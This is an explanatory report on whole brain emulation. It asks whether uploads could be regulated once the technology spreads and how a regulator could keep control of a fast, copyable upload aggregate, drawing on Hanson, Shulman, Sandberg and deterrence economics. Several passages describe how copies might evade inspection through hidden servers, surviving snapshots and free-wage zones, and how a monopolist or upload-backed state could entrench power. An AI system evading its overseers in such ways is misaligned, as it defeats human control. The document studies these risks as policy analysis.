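# Whether whole brain emulation could be closely regulated once it spreads, and how a regulator could keep control of an upload aggregate

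## What whole brain emulation is and what a regulator would have to control

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of running a human mind as software. A laboratory would scan a person's brain in fine detail, translate the scan into a computer model, and run the model. If the translation were accurate, the program would behave as that person would, keep their memories and skills, and be able to do most of their desk work. Writers on the subject call the running program an upload or an emulation. The economist Robin Hanson, who has written about uploads since the 1990s, shortens "emulation" to "em".

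Nobody has emulated a human brain. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has mapped down to its synapses (the junctions through which nerve cells signal to each other) is about one cubic millimetre, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues. Nobody can yet observe an upload, so any discussion of how to govern uploads depends heavily on describing them accurately.

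### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap that later authors build on, separate emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces what a system does. An emulation reproduces the inner causes as well. Suppose a brain has a state x, which changes from moment to moment by a rule f under some input I, and which yields outputs O through a function g:

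x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if its rule of change is the same as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of states. Brains are probably chaotic, so even an excellent model would eventually diverge from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that whatever the upload does is something the original might have done.

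Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may copy the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make up an answer. An emulation would either recall the event or report that it could not.

Press announcements blur this distinction. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, ran a model with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the numbers of a human brain, on a supercomputer in Shenzhen. But they drew the strengths and delays of the connections from statistical distributions, so the model matches a human brain in size without reproducing any particular person's brain. Its synapses also never change with experience. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train an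 AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, which also differs from scanning one brain and running it.

### The three ingredients

Emulation needs a scanner, enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model, and a computer to run the model on.

The scan has to be very fine because the thinnest nerve fibres are only about 50 nanometres across. The experts at the workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap settled on a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Existing methods that come near this destroy the tissue, since technicians fix the brain chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices and image each slice. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher Chalmers (2014) also describes tiny devices that would replace neurons one at a time, and a scan that would leave the brain intact, though he sees no technology on the horizon for such a scan. The method matters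 for the law because a destructive scan can happen only once per person, in a place with a body and heavy equipment, while a harmless one would leave the original alive alongside an upload who has the same memories and might claim the same property.

Turning images into a model is the least familiar step. Two synapses can look alike under the microscope but behave differently, and many different settings of a model's parameters can produce the same brain activity. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "compiler", a machine-learning system that would take detailed images of tissue with its molecules labelled and estimate the numbers a simulator needs, along with the uncertainty of each. Nobody has built it. To train it, researchers would need many tissue samples whose activity they had recorded before imaging them, and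 no standard collection of such samples exists. Davy Deng, a doctoral student at MIT, notes in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that biologists have the complete wiring diagram of a one-millimetre worm but still cannot emulate its brain.

The computing power an upload would need depends on how detailed the model must be. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, from broad psychological modules down to quantum interactions. Most participants in their workshop expected success somewhere between models of spiking neurons and models that also track the chemistry inside cells. The computing power required rises steeply down the list, while the understanding required tends to fall, because basic physics is better understood than the workings of a brain region. Up to a point, then, a rich laboratory could make up for gaps in neuroscience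 by buying more computers. It is still unclear which of the three ingredients will arrive last, and the answer matters for how much warning governments would get.

### Running a mind without being able to read it

In an influential comparison, Hanson likened emulating a brain to "porting" software, which means moving a program to a new kind of machine (Extropy magazine, 1994). Programmers who port a program must understand its language, but not how the program does what it does. In a brain, the language is the behaviour of small parts, such as how a synapse or a cell changes in response to its neighbours. Someone with a good model of each kind of part, and a record of every part's state and connections, could rebuild the whole brain and expect it to act like the original, while knowing almost nothing about how character or judgement arises from it.

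Sandberg and Bostrom adopt the same idea as a working hypothesis, but add that researchers would still need some understanding of brain function to know which measurements matter and to check whether the result works. Kording and colleagues' call for a compiler is a larger reservation, since it amounts to admitting that neuroscientists do not yet know the brain's language. Both reservations are about how hard it is to get an upload running at all, and they do little to help a regulator afterwards. The owner of a working upload might give inspectors the complete file of a mind on request, and neither side would know where in it to look for a plan or a lie.

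The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours is more hopeful in *Whole brain emulation*. It suggests that uploads might be easier to understand than other kinds of advanced AI, because people have long experience of understanding human minds, and that uploads might also inherit human motives. This argument has some merit, but that experience comes mostly from judging people from outside, by how they talk and what they have done before. Hanson points out that an upload may have more deliberate control over its face than a person has, which would remove some of the usual clues.

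An inspector could also test an emulation in ways that nobody can test a human. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes putting copies of a single stored mind in staged situations to learn where its loyalties lie. An inspector could repeat the same temptation a hundred times, changing one detail each time, and no copy would remember the earlier trials. A regulator who can get hold of the stored file may therefore be able to test the mind even if nobody can read its thoughts.

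Chalmers leans towards thinking that an upload would be conscious, while noting that no instrument exists to settle the point. A program that negotiates and plans like a skilled person will affect other people in the same way whether or not it is conscious. But consciousness would limit the regulator's freedom to act, because permanently switching off a conscious upload may be killing someone.

### Copying, saving, altering and speed

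Whoever controls the computer running an upload can do things to it that nobody can do to a human body, the most consequential of which is copying it. A copy starts work at once with everything the original knew, while a human worker takes about twenty years to raise and train. Hanson concludes that the number of uploads could grow as fast as factories could build machines for them and backers could provide the money.

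An operator can also save a snapshot of an upload and restart from it later. Shulman imagines a firm that saves a worker at their freshest, makes a copy for each short task, deletes it when the task is done, and starts the next copy from the same snapshot. Snapshots weaken a regulator's most obvious sanction, because deleting a running upload achieves little if a snapshot survives on a disk in another country. Uploads would have their own reason to want strict security. Hanson warns in Extropy that a person who lost a single copy to thieves might end up as millions of hidden slaves.

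Shulman suggests that operators could also alter uploads by changing the emulation software to imitate the effects of drugs or brain surgery. They could try a change on many copies and keep the few that improved. He expects most such experiments to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill. A regulator that licensed an upload as scanned may therefore know little about the same upload after six months of edits.

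Finally, an upload doesn't have to run at human speed. Faster hardware gives it more subjective time, which equals calendar time multiplied by its speed relative to a human. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* argues that speed and copying together could turn even one uploaded brain into a vast population of very fast thinkers.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of one engineer at 100 times human speed, while the regulator works at human speed. In one calendar year, each copy lives 100 years, and together the copies do 100,000 person-years of thinking.

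| Regulator's delay | Time for each copy | Thinking by all 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | about 4 days | about 11 person-years |
| 1 day | 100 days | about 270 person-years |
| 1 week | about 1.9 years | about 1,900 person-years |
| 30 days | about 8.2 years | about 8,200 person-years |

These figures are upper limits on thinking time, not estimates of output. A thousand copies of one engineer would share her blind spots, and Hanson expects large families of copies to do worse in trades that reward originality. The copies would also have to wait for anything that happens at ordinary speed, such as a chemical reaction or a reply from a human customer. No human mind has run for much longer than a century, and Hanson speculates that uploads might go mad or stop learning after a few hundred or thousand subjective years. At this speed, an upload would live through a few hundred subjective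 years within a single parliamentary term, so the company would have good reason to restart its engineer from earlier snapshots.

The number of copies and their speed also have different effects. If the computing power needed rises in proportion to speed, the same hardware could run 100,000 copies at human speed and do the same total amount of thinking, but each copy would experience a week's delay as only a week. A rule that capped the number of copies and ignored speed would push the company towards running fewer, faster copies, which are harder to supervise.

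### Many uploads acting as one

If the engineer's copies work together towards a common end, they form an upload aggregate, which is many uploads that act as one body. An aggregate could take three forms. *Superorganism*, an entry by Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala in the Alignment Forum's wiki, allows for two of them: many copies of one scan, or scans of many different people.

Copies of one person make up all or part of a lineage, which is everything that descends from one scan. They start with the same memories and aims, then diverge as their experiences differ. The law would have to settle which copies are liable for what any one of them does. Hanson suggests holding every copy liable for the acts of any other and letting the copies insure themselves as a group against fines.

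An organisation of uploads from different scans is closer to a firm or a ministry, and may be held together only by pay and rules. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply to Shulman's paper, Hanson argues that property, contracts and trade would give uploads most of the benefits of coordination without shared values. He adds that an upload could agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy exists. The boundary between such an organisation and a lineage is not sharp, because an owner could copy a whole team that works well together.

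Uploads whose minds are joined could be hard to count. In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) note that 200 to 250 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of a human brain, and they consider what would happen if similar connections joined two brains. Lightly connected minds would exchange information occasionally. The most closely connected minds could consciously recall the same things, and there might be one train of conscious thought or several. To enforce a limit on how many uploads a company may run, someone has to count them, and an inspector and the company could disagree in good faith about the number of joined minds.

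None of these forms implies that the members would die for the group. Shulman uses "superorganism" only for related uploads that are each willing to be deleted for shared aims. How likely copies are to behave this way is disputed.

### Controlling development and restricting use

A government could try to control development by stopping or licensing the research that leads to a first working upload. Or it could allow the technology and restrict its use, with rules on who may scan, copy, run, speed up or alter uploads. In 1994, Hanson mentioned a ban on uploading and tight limits on copying, but preferred to tax uploads and compensate the people who lost their wages.

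The two policies have very different targets. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 if neighbouring fields are included, so a regulator could contact all of them. These researchers also depend on expensive microscopes that are hard to hide. After release, when working methods or saved states have spread beyond the first developers, the regulator loses most of this leverage. One good scan is enough to start a lineage of any size, so controlling the scanners does not stop people from copying minds already scanned. The regulator can still target the computers, which have countless other uses, and the people and firms who run them.

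Two questions follow. The first is whether governments could restrict the uses of emulation once the technology has spread. The second is how a regulator could keep control of an upload aggregate when one week for the regulator is nearly two years for the aggregate. Keeping control means knowing what the aggregate is doing, being able to stop it, and making sure it stays stopped.

All the evidence on these two questions is indirect. The evidence on whether emulation could be closely regulated once it spreads comes from economic reasoning about who would gain by breaking the rules, models of how suddenly uploads would arrive, measurements of progress in brain research that bear on those models, and the record of governments that tried to restrict technologies already in use. The evidence on how a regulator could keep control of an upload aggregate comes from theory about whether copies would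 stay loyal to each other, experiments with near-copies that exist today, and oversight methods that engineers have so far designed for other kinds of software.

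## Why restricting the uses of emulation would be hard after release: the theory

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. To prevent a technology from doing harm, a government has to know about the harm and be able to change the technology. Collingridge argued that governments rarely manage both at once. While a technology is young and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its effects to justify changing it. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

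*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but it could not have foreseen the air pollution. By the time everyone could see the pollution, so many other things depended on cars that changing cars meant changing much else.

The early half of the dilemma fits emulation only loosely. Writers have predicted mass copying, falling wages and stolen minds since at least 1994, so governments would have more warning than they had about cars in 1908, although nobody has been able to test the predictions. The later half fits better, and emulation would be harder to control than cars because a government cannot recall a file the way it can eventually take a bad car off the road.

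Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions whose mistakes people can find quickly and correct easily. Croy objects that in the early days nobody can estimate how much harm the mistakes will do, so nobody knows how much to spend on staying flexible. That objection has less force here because the step that would be hardest to reverse is easy to identify. The first developers would take it when they let others have scan files and the software to run them.

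*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, compares the dilemma with about forty years of regulation and finds its strongest version too pessimistic. Governments have coped well with dangers confined to a few competently run facilities, and with those that arise in research, which governments fund and can pause. They have had far more trouble with general-purpose capabilities whose effects depend on the choices of many users. Emulation would begin as one of the easier cases, in a few laboratories, and become one of the harder ones on release. The article also notes that regulation often lags behind a technology and then catches up, but a late rule helps only if the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible.

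### Five places to apply a rule

A regulator could restrict the use of uploads at the scanner, the scan file, the emulation software, the computers, or the sale of the uploads' work. A leak would affect these five points very differently.

| Control point | What a rule could do before a leak | What remains after scan files and software leak |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Decide who may become an upload | Prevents new lineages, but has no effect on people already scanned |
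| Scan file or saved state | Keep each mind with licensed holders | Almost nothing, since copies are perfect and nobody can prove they deleted the last one |
| Emulation software | Build in limits on copying and speed | Covers later versions only, since users can strip the limits from the leaked one |
| Computers | License and inspect machines able to run uploads | Still works, but costs more as such machines become cheap and common |
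| Sale of the work | Check whether a firm's declared staff could have done the work | Still works on firms that sell openly in countries with the rule |

Running an emulation takes both a scan and the software to run it, so the regulator loses the middle of the table only when both have leaked. But the scan doesn't have to be stolen. In a conference talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) imagines "open source" people who would let anyone copy them and put them to work, with few restrictions, in return for the cost of the hardware. One capable volunteer of this kind would make rules about scan files nearly pointless for ordinary labour. Controlling the scanners would still help. Hanson guesses that copies of about 300 people might make up most of the upload population, so preventing one unusually dangerous person from being scanned could matter a great deal.

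The computers are the most durable of the five, because they take up space and use electricity. But an owner can buy them for a lawful purpose and switch them to running uploads later. Outsiders can also measure how much computing someone does more easily than they can learn what it is for.

Officials who instead checked sales of the uploads' work would need reliable estimates of how many people it takes to make any given product. They could also mistake a firm with very good software for one using uploads, since both get a lot done with few staff. And they would miss any owner who kept the uploads' work for private use, such as trading shares or designing weapons.

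### Why wages would fall, and what a hidden copy would earn

Hanson's argument about wages, published in Extropy, is the strongest reason to expect cheating. He starts with a single upload, a contract lawyer who has no strong feelings about having copies of herself. When someone offers to pay for a copy, she agrees if she thinks its life would be worth living, which requires it to earn enough for some minimum standard of living. If lawyers earn well above that minimum, the copy could start life in debt and pay off the loan for its own hardware, so lenders have a reason to fund it.

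The copy then faces the same choice, and so do its copies. Each new lawyer pushes the going rate down a little, and copying continues until the rate reaches the lowest wage she will accept. Other uploads may refuse to live on so little, but this won't protect their wages, because a few capable uploads who accept that wage are enough to drive wages down. This assumes that those few can't collude to keep wages up and that nobody stops them from copying themselves.

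Competition then takes wages below the lawyer's own minimum. Lenders would look for able people who are content with very little, and the copies of those people would make up more and more of the workforce. Shulman describes where this ends. As long as an upload earns more than the rent on its computer, someone will add another, until falling wages meet the rising price of computing. If w(N) is the yearly wage when N uploads compete for work, and c is the yearly cost of running one, the population grows while w(N) > c and settles where

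w(N) ≈ c

This argument is ordinary supply and demand, and it is hard to fault if copying is unrestricted and employers still want the kind of work that uploads do. Wages would take time to fall, because Hanson expects the first uploads to lack good bodies and to need to learn most jobs by working alongside others. He also expects total wealth to rise, so people who own shares or land would do well even as wages collapsed. In his 2012 talk he said that "only very draconian intervention globally could stop" the fall in wages.

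A government could cap the number of copies or set a minimum wage. Either rule keeps w above c, so an employer gains w − c a year from each unlicensed copy. The better a rule protects wages, the more an employer gains by breaking it. That incentive would disappear only after enough employers had cheated to bring wages down to c.

Hanson gave a numerical example in a debate with the bioethicist James Hughes (Hanson and Hughes 2007, *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*). Suppose running an upload costs $1 a year and regulation has raised the legal wage to $100 a year. An upload named John Smith wants to start a business that needs 10,000 workers. Hiring them legally would cost him $1,000,000 a year, while secretly running 10,000 copies of himself would cost $10,000 a year plus the expense of hiding the computers.

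An employer who underpays human staff has to worry that one of them will complain. John's staff are copies of himself, so they presumably support his plan and are unlikely to report him. Licensed uploads would have more reason to complain, since every hidden copy competes with them, but they would first have to find out that the copies exist.

### How much enforcement would be enough

Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the founding work in the economics of law enforcement, starts from the observation that nobody can take obedience for granted and that catching offenders costs money. In the simplest version of the theory, a rule deters someone who cares only about money if

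p × F > G

where p is the chance of being caught, F is the penalty and G is the gain from the offence.

John's gain is $990,000 a year, before the cost of hiding. If inspectors find one hidden operation in twenty each year, p is 0.05 and the fine has to exceed $19.8 million to deter him. But John may not have that much. If everything he owns is worth $5 million, a larger fine would deter him no more than a $5 million one, and inspectors would have to find about one operation in five. Punishments heavier than fines are also less reliable against uploads with hidden saved states.

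A milder rule is much easier to enforce, because enforcement has to be more intrusive the further a rule pushes wages from the market level. If the legal wage were $10, John would gain only $90,000, and a fine of a little over $1.8 million would deter him at the same one-in-twenty chance of detection. Hanson similarly doubted in the debate that regulation could raise upload wages to more than ten times their unregulated level.

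Hanson invented these prices for illustration, and the result depends on them. At $1 a year each, John's 10,000 workers might run on equipment no more conspicuous than an ordinary office's. If each upload cost $100,000 a year to run, the same workforce would need a billion dollars' worth of computing a year, which would be very hard to hide. If running costs fell over time, a government might be able to enforce a rule in the first years of emulation but not a decade later.

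People who discuss emulation on internet forums disagree about whether ordinary law would be enough. One side argues that the police only need to catch enough offenders to deter the rest, and that suddenly making a dozen illegal copies on a shared network would cause a noticeable jump in computer use. The other side answers that the rewards for those who aren't caught could be enormous, and that certainty would require inspecting everybody's hardware. They think only a singleton could keep such rules in force for long. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses that word for a single decision-making body at the top of the world order that can prevent challenges to itself.

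Much of this disagreement is about what the rules are for. Deterrence is enough for a government that wants most uploads to live under its labour laws and can tolerate some cheating, as governments tolerate some tax evasion. But a government that cannot tolerate even one hidden lineage needs more than deterrence, because somebody with enough to gain, or with no fear of the penalty, will take the risk. The people who say ordinary law would fall short have the better argument when the worry is an upload aggregate that could do serious harm.

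### The debate between Hanson and Hughes

In a book, Hughes called the future described in Hanson's 1994 essay a "dismal, elitist utopia". He thought legislatures could change that future, much as earlier ones had outlawed serfdom and company towns. They could limit copying and require that every upload keep at least 30% of its computing time for its own purposes.

Hughes cited his own driving as evidence about enforcement. He broke the speed limit every day on his way to work and had received two tickets in ten years. Connecticut could not afford enough police to change that, but trackers in cars would make enforcement cheap, and voters could then decide how much of it they wanted. He expected technology to make it cheaper to watch for illegal uploads in the same way. He admitted that democracies can spend unwisely on security and damage liberty in the process, citing the American response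 to terrorism.

Hanson replied with John Smith's calculations. He added that a country without wage rules, a "free wage zone", would attract the business that other countries were trying to regulate, so enforcement would require global governance. Hughes agreed on this point.

Hanson and Hughes disagree about whether a cap on copies would be worth having, and evidence about enforcement could not settle the question. A cap raises wages by preventing most of the possible uploads from existing. Hanson counts that as a real loss, though not necessarily a decisive one, if those uploads would have had lives worth living. Hughes sees nothing wrong with limiting how many more uploads are created, because he holds that only people who already exist have rights.

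Hanson says he is not recommending an unregulated market, though readers often think he is. He says economists begin with lightly regulated cases because they are easier to analyse and because actual regulation is usually light. The second reason is doubtful, since most rich countries regulate immigration and medicine heavily, and uploads raise some of the same fears. Even if uploads outnumbered humans, they would not necessarily abolish human laws. Farmers came to outnumber hunter-gatherers but took little interest in how hunter-gatherers governed themselves. Uploads who already had jobs might also want limits on new copies, for the same reasons that some workers today want limits on immigration.

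### Countries that restrict and countries that do not

Hanson wrote in 1994 that if one country bans uploading, another will eventually develop it, and the ban will only have delayed the change. Shulman argues that if uploads allow an economy to double in size every few weeks, a country that gives them free rein would soon have most of the world's wealth and could turn it into military power. Countries that restricted uploads would have to lift their restrictions or accept whatever the stronger country imposed. Shulman adds that a country populated by copies who do not mind deletion might be willing to lose 90% of them in a war, since it could use the spoils to build new hardware and quickly replace them.

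The argument depends heavily on the rate of growth. Hanson estimates that the world economy now doubles about every 15 years. As an example, a permissive country might start with a hundredth of the output of a group of countries that restrict uploads, while the group keeps growing at today's pace.

| Permissive country's economy doubles every | Time to catch up with the group |
|---|---|
| 4 weeks | about 6 months |
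| 1 year | about 7 years |
| 5 years | about 50 years |

With six months' warning, the group might not agree on a response. With seven years it could negotiate, cut off trade or rewrite its own rules, and with fifty the argument is far weaker.

The shortest doubling times come from economic models in which factories make workers as quickly as they make machines. When an audience member at Hanson's talk asked whether such growth might tear society apart, Hanson answered that growth could go no faster than people could adapt to it. A small country would also need chips and power stations, and might have to buy them from the countries trying to restrain it. A lead of weeks is possible, but it is the least secure part of Shulman's argument.

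He also assumes that no treaty is in force, though he suggests one under which rival states could send joint teams of uploads, with copies from each side, to inspect one another's territory. The teams could send home only short public messages, and their governments would regularly return them to an earlier saved state so that they could not pass on military secrets.

States could not wait long to set this up, since a country that is already far ahead has little reason to let inspectors in. A state that had banned all uploads would also have no inspectors of its own who could keep pace with fast uploads. That is an argument for licensing a few trusted uploads instead of banning them all, though it assumes that somebody can tell which uploads to trust.

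### Abuse on private servers

Some restrictions would be meant to protect uploads from their owners. A common worry is that private individuals could run servers full of uploads and do whatever they liked to them in secret. In a comment printed with the exchange between Hanson and Hughes, the writer Giulio Prisco points out that people have practised slavery wherever they could profit from it without consequences, and that a few people do terrible things for fun. He imagines someone who has their brain scanned before death and wakes up as a slave in a data-processing farm, perhaps alongside millions of copies. Prisco hopes that future versions of today's copy-protection software could guard uploads against this, but expects hackers to find ways around it.

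The deterrence condition helps much less here than with wages, because the offender may not be after money, may need only one machine, and has a victim who cannot call the police. Hanson noted in 1994 that torturing an upload need not leave physical evidence. Copying also increases the number of possible victims, so one offender in a million could have more victims than any criminal in history.

Pessimists also argue that modern governments respect people's rights partly because people can rise up against them, which uploads shut inside a private server cannot do. Official protection might therefore weaken over the years even if the original laws were good. Optimists answer that carefully chosen early uploads could help write and enforce the rules. Hanson advised integrating uploads as fully as possible into ordinary society. That would probably help uploads who have colleagues and neighbours,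 but would do little for those nobody knows about.

To stop hidden cruelty to uploads, a government would have to search private computers, including ones where law-abiding uploads live. Such searches would be the strongest protection for uploads, but they would also invade the privacy of the law-abiding ones far more than a house search invades a person's.

### Monopoly or open access

Some people concerned about safety conclude that emulation should stay heavily regulated or in the hands of a monopoly. They worry that an operator could repeatedly alter copies and keep the cleverest. Each round might also change what the copies care about, so a careful operator would go slowly and stop early. But this caution is useful only if everyone who can run the process is equally careful. Thousands of independent operators almost certainly could not agree to such limits and keep to them, as a few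 licence holders could.

The case for open access begins with distrust of whoever holds the licence. Shulman notes that a government with one set of loyal saved states could copy them into an entire police force and army, and use it to uphold a liberal constitution or to make a tyranny permanent. Hanson also worries about inequality, because copies of a few dozen people might fill nearly every job if the first uploads get a long head start. Collingridge's work also gives openness some support. Genus and Stirling explain that he favoured a range of technical options, and that many small units leave a society more room to change course than a few very large ones.

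Which side people take depends largely on whether they fear accidents or the powerful more. But a closed policy is easier to reverse, because a monopolist can open up later, while nobody can take back an open release. Collingridge's test of preferring mistakes that people can correct therefore favours starting closed, as long as somebody outside the monopoly can hold it to account. Otherwise, the monopolist could use its head start to make itself impossible to remove, which would be as hard to correct as a leak.

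### How much governments would care

The deterrence condition takes the chance of being caught as given, but a government largely sets that chance by hiring inspectors and passing search laws. Hanson's arithmetic doesn't include how much enforcement voters would pay for or how much intrusion they would accept. He has given reasons to expect both strict and light regulation. In 1994 he expected that politicians who panic over genetic modification and foreign workers would react even more strongly to "machine-people" competing for jobs, and might forbid uploading or copying. In 2007 he relied on the observation that regulation is usually light. Fear of an upload aggregate might persuade the public to accept searches that it would never tolerate to enforce a minimum wage. But cheap goods and rising share prices might also lead people to accept uploads before any strict law had passed.

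The theory is also a poor guide to how many people would cheat. It assumes that people break the law whenever they would gain by it, but many pay taxes they could safely evade. Such honesty would help to sustain labour rules, which can survive a minority of cheats, but it would help little where one determined owner with a leaked scan could do great damage. How governments behaved when they tried to restrict earlier technologies is better evidence on both points than any calculation of incentives. Even a determined government would need time to train inspectors and negotiate treaties, and how much time it had would depend on how suddenly uploads became cheap enough to run in large numbers.

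## Whether late, hardware-heavy emulation would give governments time: the argument and the models

Scientists might learn how to scan and model a brain before computers are cheap enough to run the model. If emulation is hardware-limited in this way, governments would probably have years to prepare. Sandberg and Bostrom gave the reasons briefly in their 2008 roadmap, and later writers have added detail.

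Governments would get their first warning from animal emulations. Small brains need less computing than large ones, so researchers with a working method but too little computing power to emulate a human would start with an insect, then a mouse, then perhaps a monkey. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, puts the human brain at about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain. If the computing needed rises with volume and its price halves every two years, a laboratory that can just afford to emulate a mouse could afford to emulate a human on the same budget about 22 years later. If excitement about the mouse increased the budget a hundredfold, the wait would be about nine years.

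The first human uploads would be few, because a project that can barely afford one could not afford a second. In a guest post reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), the economist James Miller imagined a first upload that runs on billions of dollars' worth of hardware and takes ten seconds to simulate each second of human thought. A computer that size is hard to hide, but Miller pointed out that the builders could rent one. He roughly estimated that $300 million would rent about $3 billion worth of off-peak computing power for a thousand hours, or about six weeks, which might be long enough to prove that the upload worked. The company renting out the machines would notice such a large customer but might not know what the customer was doing.

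After that, the number of uploads would rise only as computers got cheaper or somebody spent more. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that emulation would then be under firmer political or economic control than if the last step were a scientific discovery. With a late discovery, the computers would already be in place, and researchers could go from simple animals to humans quickly and on small budgets.

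But if cost is the only obstacle to the first upload, a government can get one earlier by paying more. If hardware costs halve every two years, a state willing to pay a thousand times as much as a private laboratory could have its upload about 20 years sooner. Miller expected that once people saw cheap uploads coming, governments would put trillions of dollars into crash programmes. He thought the American and Chinese militaries might each take risks that both would rather avoid, for fear of losing the race.

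### Two meanings of "late"

"Late" can mean that computing power arrives late relative to the other technologies emulation needs, or that emulation itself arrives at a late date. Writers who meant the date have concluded that an earlier arrival is gentler, which sounds like the opposite of the claim that late emulation would give governments time.

Shulman and Sandberg (2010) discussed the question for AI in general in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, and Sandberg summarised their conference talk in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If the software for human-level AI is easy to write, the first such system will appear as soon as a leading project can afford the hardware, with little left over for copies. If the software is hard to write, computers keep improving in the meantime, and the breakthrough comes when there is already a hardware overhang,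 meaning enough computing power in place to run many or very fast copies at once. Hiring more researchers may not prevent this, because experiments have to follow one another. Sandberg doubted that 10,000 people working for one year could beat 1,000 people working for ten. He added that there would be the same overhang for uploads if neuroscience turned out to be the slow part.

*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) also concludes that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual.

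These claims fit together if one compares the date of arrival with the date on which computers became good enough. Let t_H be the year in which a project can first afford the computing for one upload, and T the year in which the first upload actually runs. If the price of computing halves every d years, the money that would have bought one upload in t_H buys this many in T:

2^((T − t_H)/d)

If computing is the last requirement to be met, T equals t_H and the answer is one. If the neuroscience is finished 20 years after t_H and computing prices halve every two years, the answer is about 1,000. Faster neuroscience makes T earlier without changing t_H, so for a given computing requirement, an earlier arrival is more gradual. A late arrival does no harm by itself. If a brain needs vastly more computing than people now expect, t_H will be late too, and an arrival in 2100 could be as gradual as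 one in 2050.

Sandberg wrote in 2010 that it was hard to argue coherently that AI would arrive late but smoothly. That case is easier to make for emulation, because nobody knows to within several powers of ten how much computing power emulating a brain would take.

On this argument, a government that wants emulation to arrive gradually should fund scanning and neuroscience now, because delaying brain research while chip makers carry on would build up a hardware overhang. Sandberg suggested as much in *Why early singularities are softer*. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that partial emulations could give AI developers dangerous knowledge of the brain's algorithms before anybody had a whole emulation. Sandberg had already considered this possibility and thought it relatively benign, because AI that came early for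 this reason would still be limited by scarce hardware. His answer is weaker now than it was in 2010, because companies now own millions of AI chips.

### Sandberg's simulation

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to estimate when emulation might arrive and which ingredient would come last. A Monte Carlo model draws each uncertain quantity at random, works out the result, and repeats this many times. In Sandberg's version, the first upload appears when four conditions hold:

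- Computers are powerful enough to run a brain in the necessary detail.
- Some project has the budget to buy that much computing.
- A scanner can capture at least one human brain in that detail.
- Neuroscientists can turn the scan into a working model.

Sandberg centred his estimate of the necessary detail on models of the electrical behaviour of neurons and let it vary by about one level in either direction. He let budgets range from $1 million to $1 billion. He fitted S-shaped curves to historical computing prices, so that progress eventually levelled off. He assumed that serious work on scanning would begin at some point in the next 30 years and take about another decade. He gave neuroscience a much wider range of finishing dates because he saw no reliable way to predict progress on such an open-ended problem.

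He ran 100,000 scenarios, then repeated the exercise with a different set of historical computing data.

| Computing data | Median arrival | Hardware last | Neuroscience last | Scanning last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main data | 2064 | 56% | 35% | 8% |
| Alternative data | 2059 | 32% | 51% | 17% |

When Sandberg changed only the historical computing data, neuroscience replaced hardware as the ingredient that most often arrived last. This is probably partly because the percentages above exclude runs in which emulation never arrived. Computing levelled off too soon for emulation in 51% of runs with the alternative data, against 20% with the main data. When he replaced the S-shaped curves with steady exponential growth at the long-run rate, the median moved to 2115 and hardware generally came last.

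Sandberg described the inputs as his own guesses and told readers to take the predictions "with a great deal of salt", so the 56% is a weak reason to expect hardware to come last. Twelve more years of brain research and chip-making have also given people better information about all three ingredients. The simulation is more useful for showing how much depends on the order in which they arrive. When hardware came last, emulation also tended to arrive at a later date, so the two meanings of "late" often coincided, though partly because Sandberg assumed that scanning research would start within 30 years.

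### How many uploads a million dollars would buy

Sandberg defined "overshoot" as the number of uploads that a million dollars can run when emulation arrives. He chose a million dollars because an upload begins to compete with a human worker at roughly that price.

If hardware comes last, overshoot must be between 0.001 and 1, because the first upload uses a project's whole computing budget of between $1 million and $1 billion. No such ceiling applies if neuroscience or scanning comes last. The densest cluster of runs had an overshoot below 1,000, but the upper tail reached several billion and more. In those extreme cases, a brain needs surprisingly little computing and the discovery comes after chips have been getting cheaper for decades. Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take them. Even an overshoot of 1,000 would be a shock, since a firm with $1 billion could start a million uploads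 on the first day.

Electricity use differs in the same way. Most of the first uploads in the simulation needed much more power than a living brain, and a few needed more than the world's electricity output. Sandberg expected energy to constrain early, hardware-limited uploads in particular, which would help a government looking for them. An upload made possible by a late discovery in neuroscience might use very little power.

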